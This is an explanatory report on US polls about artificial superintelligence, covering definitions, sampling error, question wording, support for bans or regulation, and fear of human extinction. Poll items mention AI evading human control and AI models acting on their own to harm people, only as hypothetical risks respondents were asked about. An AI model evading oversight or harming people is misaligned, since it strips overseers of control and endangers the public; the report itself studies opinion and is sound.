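# What the public and young people think of artificial superintelligence and of what it means for being human

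## What superintelligence means and how attitudes to it are measured

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that would greatly exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several large AI companies have said that they intend to build it. Pollsters, psychologists and education researchers have asked the public, including schoolchildren, whether anyone should build it, when it will arrive, how dangerous it would be and what would remain distinctive about humans afterwards. The answers vary a good deal between studies, partly because people disagree and partly because researchers use the same words for very different kinds of AI or recruit respondents in different ways.

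In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good argued that machines clever enough to improve themselves would rapidly leave human intelligence far behind, which he called an "intelligence explosion". Live Science, a science news site, discusses Good's argument alongside a 2012 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a system's intelligence and its goals are independent of each other. If so, a superintelligent machine could pursue aims unrelated to human welfare. Fears of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, often start from this possibility.

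### Human-level, general and superhuman AI

Human-level AI could do roughly everything a typical human mind can do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser term for AI that handles a wide range of tasks, unlike a chess program, which handles one. A general system could still do most things worse than an ordinary person, but many writers treat the two terms as synonyms. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, lies beyond both, though how far beyond is disputed. Tim Rocktäschel, an AI researcher at University College London and Google DeepMind, told Live Science that ASI might follow AGI within a few years, because people would use human-level AI to improve AI. He also reported a common objection, that no human is highly capable across a wide range of tasks, so perhaps no single model can be either.

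Survey researchers have to explain these ideas in a few sentences. One of the fullest attempts is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Respondents first read about "Expert-level AI", described as autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and perform as well as skilled human experts across many tasks, such as running a research project from start to finish, treating patients or teaching a university course. Later they read about "Superhuman AI", systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman could take only months or weeks, and that critics warn of extreme risks while proponents see enormous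 benefits. The results therefore show what people think after reading a short briefing, which may differ from what they would have answered without one.

A 2018 survey of Americans, described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, used a different threshold. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, asked about machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Outperforming the median person is much easier than outperforming a skilled expert, but GovAI's definition also includes jobs such as plumbing and nursing, which are missing from Bryson Gillette's list of mostly desk-bound work. An AI that wrote excellent contracts but could not do plumbing might meet the 2025 expert-level definition and fail GovAI's. A machine slightly better than average at every job would meet GovAI's definition but not the expert-level one.

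The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to digital minds, deliberately left "AGI", "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" undefined in its survey to learn how people respond to the words alone (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). This is closer to how people meet these words in the news, but it also makes the answers hard to interpret. In the institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, the median respondent expects AGI sooner than human-level AI, but gives human-level AI and superintelligence the same date. Perhaps people expect an almost instant jump from human-level AI to superintelligence, or perhaps the two phrases just sound alike to them.

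Terms also change when survey results are reported. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which summarises the Bryson Gillette poll, at one point uses the phrase "human-level AI systems", although respondents had read about machines as good as experts. Live Science reports that 2,778 AI researchers gave even odds of ASI by 2047, but the researchers had answered a question about high-level machine intelligence. That survey defined this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a very demanding standard but not the same as greatly exceeding every human mind.

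### How close the prospect is

Respondents in 2018 were judging something close to fiction, which is no longer the case in December 2026. YouGov's one-question poll *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (21 November 2026) asked about the future, but AI had already done this. It has settled problems that defeated the best mathematicians, including, that same month, the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. The blogger djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. AI agents also often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% unaided. Performance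 remains uneven, however. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Existing systems now fit parts of Bryson Gillette's description of superhuman AI, such as solving mathematical problems that humans have struggled with for centuries, but they do not yet fit the part about "virtually all cognitive tasks".

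### The federal renaming

The US government has since made the vocabulary harder to use. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official letters, websites and reports. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, points out that the legal scope stays the same. For now "SI" takes over the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that humans set, including a program that recommends films.

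Usage is mixed so far. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Trump has called people who do so "the enemy". In the week of Giella's article, Senator Bernie Sanders used "superintelligence" in its older sense when he called for a ban on it.

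This may make polls taken after the order harder to interpret, though it does not affect earlier ones. When asked whether Congress should ban superintelligence, one respondent may picture a machine more intelligent than any human and another may picture ChatGPT. The word has also become associated with a political party, so some people may answer according to what they think of the president. A pollster could check for both effects by giving a random half of the sample only the word and the other half a full definition.

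### Transhumanism

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies, minds and lifespans. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay. The methods usually discussed are brain implants, gene editing, drugs that slow ageing, and mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. Human enhancement is a narrower term for technology that raises healthy people's abilities above normal, such as an implant that lets a hearing person pick up ultrasound. It excludes treatment, such as an implant that restores a deaf person's hearing. Surveys often cover superintelligent machines and the alteration of humans together, although someone can welcome either one and reject the other. Bryson Gillette listed "ending disease, aging, and death" and the expansion of human capabilities and consciousness among the possible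 benefits of superhuman AI. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis asked about extinction, mind uploading, and global bans on "AI-enhanced humans" and "robot-human hybrids" in the same questionnaire.

### Samples and weights

In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers the population, so everyone has a known chance of selection. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation NORC, interviews members of a standing panel that NORC recruits at random. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for online surveys, often for small rewards. For their 2023 survey, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis recruited 1,099 US adults through commercial panels such as Ipsos iSay and Dynata.

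Neither method produces a sample that exactly matches the population, because some groups answer surveys more readily than others. Researchers therefore weight the results. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of a sample, each of their answers counts double and each older person's answer counts for about 0.89. The age shares then match the population, but the result depends heavily on a few young respondents. If they happen to be unusual for their age group, weighting doubles the resulting error.

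Statisticians express this loss of precision as a design effect, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. A common approximation divides the average of the squared weights by the square of the average weight. For the sample just described this gives 1.11, so 1,000 interviews provide about as much information as 900 unweighted ones. Real surveys adjust for many traits at once and usually lose more precision.

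### A worked example of sampling error

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults with a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. Interviewing ended on 28 September 2026, the day before the renaming order. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of people and p the share who give a certain answer. The margin is widest at p = 0.5, which is the value pollsters normally use. With n = 2,140 the formula yields 2.1 points. The reported figure is about 1.37 times as large, and because the design effect applies to the variance, it equals the square of that ratio, about 1.9. In terms of precision, AP-NORC's 2,140 interviews are worth roughly 1,100 from a simple random sample.

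Young people are usually a small part of such a poll, so their results have wider margins of error. For an illustrative subgroup of 300 respondents under 30, the simple formula gives a margin of 5.7 points. Assuming the design effect is the same in the subgroup as in the whole sample, the margin rises to about 7.7 points, so a result of 50% is compatible with anything from 42% to 58%. The margin on the difference between this group and the other 1,840 respondents is a little over 8 points, because it includes the uncertainty in both groups. A five-point gap between younger and older respondents in a poll of this size would therefore be very weak evidence of a real difference.

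The usual margin of error assumes random selection. In an opt-in sample, nobody knows what chance each person had of being included, so a margin of error also requires assuming that, after weighting for characteristics such as age, sex and education, the volunteers think like similar people who didn't volunteer. This is doubtful for questions about AI, because people who take surveys online may well use AI more than other people do, and Bryson Gillette found that frequent users are more open to a role for technology companies in AI development. The census doesn't count AI users, so researchers can't use it to weight for AI use. Suppose half the population uses AI regularly, 50% of users and 70% of non-users want a ban, and 70% of an online panel are users. True support for a ban is 60%, but the panel would give 56%, even if it were ten times larger.

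The margin of error in Bryson Gillette's own poll makes the results look more precise than they are. The firm contacted people by text message and through an online panel, describes all of them as randomly selected, weighted the results, and states a margin of 2.2 points. The simple formula gives exactly that figure for 2,000 people, with no allowance for weighting. With AP-NORC's design effect, the margin would be 3.0 points. A random draw from a panel represents only that panel, unless its members were themselves drawn at random from the public. Probability panels are also imperfect samples of the public, because many of the people they invite decline, but their researchers at least know whom they invited.

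### Questions, salience and interviews

A forced choice makes respondents pick one of the stated options. AP-NORC asked which party people trust more on AI and let them answer "neither", which 39% did, more than chose either party. Without that option, many of them would have been counted as supporters of one party. Leaving people with no opinion out of the percentages can also make support look higher. On many items, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis report agreement as a share of those who had an opinion. If 60 people in 100 agree, 20 disagree and 20 have no view, the reported figure is 75%.

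Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about. AI has low salience for a voter who tells a pollster that it worries them a great deal but doesn't mention it when asked to name the country's main problems. In Bryson Gillette's poll, a majority were concerned about AI's long-term effects on society, but only about half had thought about them with any frequency. Public First, a polling and research company, found that 44% of Americans did not know that leading AI labs were aiming for superintelligence. Many answers about superintelligence are therefore opinions that people form on the spot, which a change of wording can shift more easily than settled views.

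Interviews and essays let people answer in their own words. Researchers often study these answers with thematic analysis, in which they label each passage with a short code and then group the codes into recurring themes. For example, they might code a student's remark that "there'd be no point in learning to draw" as "loss of motivation" and group that code with similar ones under a theme about purpose.

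Thirty interviews are good for finding out what ideas people have and how they connect them, for example whether a fear of unemployment is about money or about being needed. They are also fairly good for finding common views. If one person in ten holds an opinion, the chance that at least one of 30 randomly chosen interviewees holds it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. For an opinion held by one in a hundred, the chance drops to 26%. Thirty interviews are too few to measure how widespread a view is. If 15 of the 30 express it, the margin of error is about 18 points either way even under random selection, and interviewers rarely select at random. They interview the pupils of a willing teacher, or students who answered a notice.

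## Should superintelligence be built? Two US surveys with different answers

In autumn 2025, a pollster working for the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of US adults opposed building superhuman AI, either permanently or until developers can control it and make it safe. The AI Policy Institute, a US think tank that campaigns for AI safety rules, asked likely voters to choose between a ban on more powerful AI and mandatory safety standards. Only 21% chose the ban, which is the main result reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the organisations described different bans and offered different alternatives. When the alternative was no regulation at all, 63% chose the AI Policy Institute's ban.

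### The October 2025 statement and the date of the poll

The Future of Life Institute released its poll together with an open letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement but regards it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He sees it as a request for adequate safety measures.

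The press release now carries the date 27 March 2026, which is about five months too late. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared on 22 October 2025, and Fortune (2025) covered both the statement and the poll that day. The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, conducted the interviews from 29 September to 5 October 2025, so the answers do not reflect the half year of AI news between the interviews and the date on the press release.

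### What 2,000 adults wanted in 2025

After the briefings described in the previous section, respondents said how developers should proceed with each kind of AI. The two strictest answers were that nobody should ever develop it and that developers should do so only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe. The two most permissive were to develop it through normal business processes and to develop it as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette calls people who chose either strict answer "not bought in", those who chose either permissive answer "bought in", and a middle group "ambiguous".

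| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is controllable and safe | 40% | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| "Bought in" | 17% | 16% |

About 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The share answering "never" is 13 points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, but fewer people chose to wait, so these two strict answers together rise by only seven points. The share of enthusiasts barely changes, so the prospect of superhuman AI seems mostly to harden the views of people who were already cautious.

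The headline figure of 64% combines the 34% who would accept superintelligence once it is shown to be safe with the 30% who said it should never be built. Fortune reported that 64% agreed that developers should wait until the technology is provably safe and controllable, although nearly half of those people had said "never". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the two figures separately. Transformer's publisher receives donations from the Future of Life Institute.

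Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further in the press release, where Hardin quotes him as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted the 5% who wanted maximum speed from 100%. The remaining 95% includes about 11% who were content with normal business development, the ambiguous group, and people who were unsure. The poll supports a claim about roughly two-thirds of adults, not 95%. The pollster's figures also contain small discrepancies. Bryson Gillette reports the "bought in" share for expert-level AI as just under one in ten in its summary and as 17% in its detailed results.

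### Regulation, expected dates and harm

In a separate set of questions, respondents rated several approaches to advanced AI one at a time, so they could support more than one. "Slow, heavily regulated" development was supported by 73% and opposed by 12%, and testing like that for new medicines was about as popular. The Future of Life Institute reports that 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. At least 37% must therefore have supported both heavy regulation and a pause, which suggests that many people see the two as degrees of caution rather than rival policies.

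Some respondents probably agreed with almost anything. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on what they knew about current AI capabilities. In the lowest-scoring group, heavy regulation and an immediate pause were the two most popular approaches, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development.

Forty-nine percent of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. About two-thirds thought advanced AI had at least a 61% chance of causing "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who trusts that safeguards will be in place could give a very high number here and still think harm is unlikely overall. But around half expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and minimal safeguards were the most common expectation for superhuman AI.

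Respondents also rated possible benefits and risks as reasons for or against building superhuman AI. Solving major scientific challenges was rated a good reason to build it by 67%, and 66% rated possible human extinction a good reason not to. Oddly, between 22% and 24% called each of the six risks a bad reason not to develop the technology, including extinction and a change in human values. Some may have found the risks unconvincing, but the phrase "a bad reason not to" is also easy to misread.

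### Earlier surveys, including one that cannot represent anyone

The Future of Life Institute's poll was probably not the first large public survey on the development of general AI and superintelligence, although the institute said it was, to its knowledge. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019), now called GovAI, had asked 2,000 US adults in June 2018 whether they supported developing high-level machine intelligence. The Sentience Institute asked about bans in 2023.

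The Future of Life Institute had also put the question to the public. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) published answers from the first 14,866 people to complete a web questionnaire, open to anyone, that accompanied his book *Life 3.0*. He asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether they would like an AI helper to be conscious, and which of twelve possible futures described in the book they liked best.

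The survey's 14,866 participants selected themselves, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 0.8 points, does not apply. People who visit the website of an organisation devoted to the dangers of advanced AI, or who have just bought a book about it, differ from other people in the opinions the survey measured, and neither weighting nor more volunteers would correct that. The survey is still useful as a record of the questions that interested people in 2017.

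### The AI Policy Institute's pairs

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. It weighted the results by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and reports a margin of error of 4.2 points. This is larger than the 3.1 points for a simple random sample of this size, so the institute has made some allowance for the weighting.

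The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes the three policies at the centre of the questionnaire. "No regulation" would impose no regulatory requirements on AI systems and make users responsible for any illegal activity. "Regulatory guardrails" would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. The "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research proves that such systems would be safe.

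Respondents saw the policies two at a time:

- Guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, with 14% not sure.
- Guardrails beat the ban by 66% to 21%, with 13% not sure.
- The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, with 19% not sure.

Support for an almost identically worded ban therefore differs by 42 points between two questions in the same survey, so neither the passage of time nor a difference in sample can explain the gap. The gap appears in both parties. Among Democrats, 73% supported the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but 26% did when the alternative was guardrails. Among Republicans, the figures were 56% and 18%.

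Both answers are rational for a voter who ranks guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation third. That voter will choose the ban over no regulation, and guardrails over the ban. Paired questions are good at revealing such rankings, but a single pair can make a second choice look like a first. The AI Policy Institute also interprets the 63% as a rejection of no regulation more than a call for prohibition.

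It repeated the exercise with data centres. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep new ones out of their community and 21% would allow them. When the alternative came with AI guardrails, 38% still wanted to keep them out and 47% would allow them. Between guardrails and no rules, 73% chose guardrails and 6% chose no rules. Support for the data-centre ban fell by 19 points, less than half the fall for the AI ban. One likely reason is that rules about AI systems don't address some objections to having a data centre nearby, such as noise, water and electricity bills.

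### Eight ways of asking about oversight

The AI Policy Institute also compared eight questions about federal oversight. In five, people chose between two approaches, and in the other three they said whether they supported or opposed a single proposal.

| Oversight option | Alternative | For oversight | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
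| Formal review, as for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required review before release | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | Oppose | 71% | 13% |
| Formal review process before release | Oppose | 65% | 19% |
| National-security testing by government | Oppose | 59% | 23% |

A majority chose oversight in all eight versions of the question, so the finding that most voters want some oversight does not depend on one choice of words. The size of the majority does vary with the wording, and it is largest when the alternative is no regulation, a position few politicians would describe in those words. The institute did not test a ban in eight versions, so this result does not show that support for a ban would be equally consistent.

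### The two questionnaires side by side

The surveys differ mainly in how they count moderately cautious people, such as someone who wants powerful AI but only with proof that people can control it. In the 2025 poll, that person chooses to wait for safety, and the Future of Life Institute counts the answer towards the 64% who reject the current course. In the 2026 survey, the same person can choose guardrails, which include protection against AI evading human control, and is then counted as opposing the ban.

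The AI Policy Institute's own results suggest that many people are in this position. In its survey, 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI "smarter than humans" until they can demonstrate control, which is close to the conditional prohibition in the October 2025 statement. Yet 66% of the same sample preferred guardrails to a ban, so at least 48% of respondents must have given both answers.

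The two prohibitions also cover different things, so a person could easily support one and oppose the other. The ban in the 2026 survey would apply even to a slightly better chatbot or medical model, and its wording did not include the word "superintelligence". The 2025 survey's option of never building superhuman AI would not restrict AI below that level, but it was permanent.

A later poll in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) helps to separate the effect of the question's wording from the effect of its format. On 19 and 20 February 2026, 1,004 likely voters read a sentence almost identical to the one in the October statement and said how far they agreed with it. Forty-five per cent agreed strongly, 24% agreed somewhat, 9% disagreed, and 24% were not sure. The table compares these results with the other measures of support for stopping development.

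| Survey | What would stop | What else people could choose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | All AI more powerful than today's, until proven safe | Guardrails | 21% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same | No regulation | 63% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI, permanently | A range from waiting for safety to full speed | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Advanced AI, until proven safe | Oppose, or neither support nor oppose | 64% |
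| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Superintelligence, until there is scientific consensus and public support | Disagree, or not sure | 69% |

The three high figures come from questions where the only alternatives were no rules, opposition or having no view. The two low figures come from questions that also offered a cautious way to continue. This pattern is tentative because there are few questions and the bans they describe differ in scope. The strongest evidence for it is the comparison within the AI Policy Institute's survey, where the questions differed almost only in the alternative offered.

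### Could the sponsors have tilted the answers?

Both sponsors have a stake in the results. The Future of Life Institute wrote the statement that its poll accompanied, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. In *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, the AI Policy Institute describes itself as an organisation meant to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and says it wants to press lawmakers to act.

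In that earlier release, the institute reported that it had forced voters to choose between several approaches to AI, and that 80% preferred mandated safety measures while 24% preferred self-regulation by companies. Those shares add up to 104%, which is impossible if each voter picked only one approach, so the published questionnaires are worth checking.

The AI Policy Institute says that in the 2026 survey it set most policy options against their strongest objection. Several questions do this. For example, before answering the question on national-security testing, people read that critics fear government influence over private companies and slower American progress. The three central pairs, however, leave out the case against guardrails. Their guardrails option mentions bioweapons and loss of control but no drawbacks, and their no-regulation option mentions no benefits, such as faster medical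 research. A fairer wording would also tell people what guardrails might delay.

The order of the questions may have mattered too. By the time respondents reached the central pairs, they had read repeatedly about cyberattacks and bioweapons. They had also said whether they agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. Eighty-four percent of all respondents agreed, but the item combines a factual claim with a political demand, so a person who accepts only one cannot answer accurately.

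The AI Policy Institute defends its polling by citing a 2023 test in which the polling firm YouGov asked a different sample a set of the institute's questions and got similar results. This is decent evidence that the institute's panel is not unusual, but it doesn't show whether the questions were slanted, because YouGov used the same wording.

The briefing in the Future of Life Institute's poll gave both sides, and respondents don't seem to have simply repeated it. It raised the possibility of a very rapid step from expert-level to superhuman AI, but Bryson Gillette found that few expected one. The waiting option is a bigger problem, because hardly anyone wants to build a dangerous machine before it is safe, and the option doesn't specify who would confirm its safety or what people would give up while they waited. The February 2026 poll has a similar weakness, because it used agree-or-disagree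 questions and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Even so, its respondents distinguished between proposals, with 83% agreeing that powerful AI needs a shutdown mechanism, 14 points more than backed the prohibition.

Sponsorship could therefore have raised support for restrictions in both surveys. But it doesn't explain the gap between 63% and 21% well, because the same sponsor wrote both questions.

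### What other pollsters found

Polls by organisations that don't campaign on AI support the broad finding that Americans want more control over it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's probability sample think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

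The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, comes closest to testing how people respond to a serious case against regulation. Respondents were receptive to the argument that rules may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for domestic regulation. Support for oversight is therefore unlikely to be just a product of one-sided questions.

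The evidence on prohibition is thinner and less consistent. Common Dreams reports that the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September 2026 about a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. It found 68% in favour and 25% opposed, but people who liked only the pause had to accept or reject the whole package. Later that month, Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters and found that 58% opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, found instead that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is much closer to the view of the voters who preferred guardrails to a ban.

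## Fear of human extinction: the US polls of 2026

In early June 2026, 27% of US registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports these results from a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, a US magazine. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction was likely, or 25% of all voters, did not name AI among their top two issues.

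The figures also allow a comparison that Jain doesn't make. Roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with between 5% and 6% of those who did not call extinction likely. The first group who named AI were about 2% of all voters, some 60 people in the sample, and the second were about 4%. Rounding could move either the 7% or the 5% to 6% by a point or two. Thinking that AI will probably end humanity therefore made little or no difference to whether a voter named it as a top issue.

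### A catastrophe that few voters rank highly

The gap between those two answers reflects AI's low salience. Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which goes too far. A person who can choose only two issues may rank AI third and so leave it out. Someone who expects extinction in a century or two can sensibly rank this year's rent above it. Voters also have little reason to prioritise an issue on which neither party seems better. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

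Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. The poll offers some support for this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. Jain compares the situation to abortion before 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, which had protected abortion rights nationally. Polls had shown that ending Roe was unpopular, but they did little to predict how much it would hurt Republicans. If AI follows that pattern, the 6% could rise quickly after a visible disaster, and the 27% would be of little use in predicting when that would happen.

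### The warnings of September 2026 and the polls that followed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The news spread after a senior colleague put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the leading US companies to slow down together. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. President Trump dismissed the warnings.

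Several pollsters began surveys within weeks. Politico commissioned a poll from Public First, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes. CBS News, the Quinnipiac University Poll and AP-NORC also ran surveys. YouGov polled with The Economist and published the results in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

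| Poll | Sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate (17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate) |
| CBS News, published 18 September | Americans nationwide | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
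| YouGov, 18–21 September | Americans nationwide | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults, probability panel | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

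Only the Politico and Quinnipiac results are about human survival. An AI model could harm people without harming everyone, and a person may think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or electricity prices. AP-NORC has the best sample of the five polls, but its 64% doesn't measure how many people fear extinction.

News reports rounded the Politico result up to "about two-thirds". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the exact total. The word "terrified" in Landymore's headline is too strong for people who see a moderate risk. In a spring poll by YouGov (2026), respondents could choose any number of feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" but only 23% chose "scared". The poll preceded the warnings, so the share who feel scared may have grown since, but it would have had to more than double to justify the headline.

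Public First states a margin of error of 2.2 points for its Politico poll, which is what the simple formula gives for 2,064 people, with no allowance for weighting. YouGov's margin does account for weighting. In its spring poll, the weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.809, which gives a design effect of 1 + 0.809², or 1.65. This raises the margin for 1,099 people from 3.0 to 3.8 points, the figure YouGov states. A similar adjustment would raise the Politico poll's margin to about 2.8 points, still far too small to change the finding that a majority sees at least a moderate risk.

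About half of respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible, since a person can believe a company's warning about its product and distrust the company for continuing to build it.

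### Why the totals run from 27% to 73%

In US polls taken within four months of each other in 2026, 27% of voters called human extinction likely, 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk of it and 73% were concerned. Most of the spread between these figures could arise even if nobody had changed their mind, so they don't necessarily show rapidly growing alarm.

If each respondent has a rough probability of extinction in mind, "likely" should mean more than 50%. "Moderate risk" can mean a much lower probability, because most patients would consider a 10% chance of dying on the operating table at least a moderate risk. "Concerned" depends on both how probable an event is and how bad it would be, so someone who gives extinction a 1% chance can reasonably be very concerned.

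One set of beliefs can produce all three headlines. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, with numbers invented to match the polls, 27 put the chance of extinction above 50%, 36 put it between 5% and 50%, and 37 put it lower. If a 5% chance counts as a moderate risk, 63 people see at least a moderate risk. If ten people in the lowest group worry anyway because the stakes are so high, 73 are concerned.

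The answer options also affect the results. Politico's 63% includes 26% who chose "moderate", an easy choice for people with no firm view. Without them, the total is 37%. YouGov's spring poll asked how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 45%. Another 18% were not sure. Quinnipiac's question was milder, because it asked about something that "could potentially threaten" survival rather than something that will end it, and only about 2% of its respondents gave no answer. Leaving out people without an opinion raises YouGov's figure to 54% and Quinnipiac's to 74%, which cuts the gap from 28 points to 20. The remaining gap probably reflects some mixture of Quinnipiac's milder wording, different ways of recruiting respondents and the news between the two polls.

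Naming AI in the question may itself raise reported concern. In a separate survey in early 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, four points lower than the figure for AI. The broader question should have given the higher number, since anyone who fears extinction from AI should also fear it from some technology. The difference is within the margin of error, but it's in the direction one would expect if a general word brings fewer frightening examples to mind.

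SmarterArticles reports an October 2025 survey by Yahoo News and YouGov in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. That is almost double The Argument's 27%, although both totals count people who said "likely". Yahoo's sample included adults who aren't registered to vote, "somewhat likely" lets people agree without much commitment, and some respondents may think humanity could be "destroyed" even if some people survived. It is unclear whether these differences explain the whole 26-point gap, so it is best to name the poll when quoting the share of Americans who think extinction "likely".

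### Liberals have moved and conservatives have not

Comparisons over time are more reliable when the pollster keeps the question the same. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. The figures are now 61% and 44%. Liberals are now 17 points more likely than conservatives to be concerned, almost entirely because concern rose among liberals.

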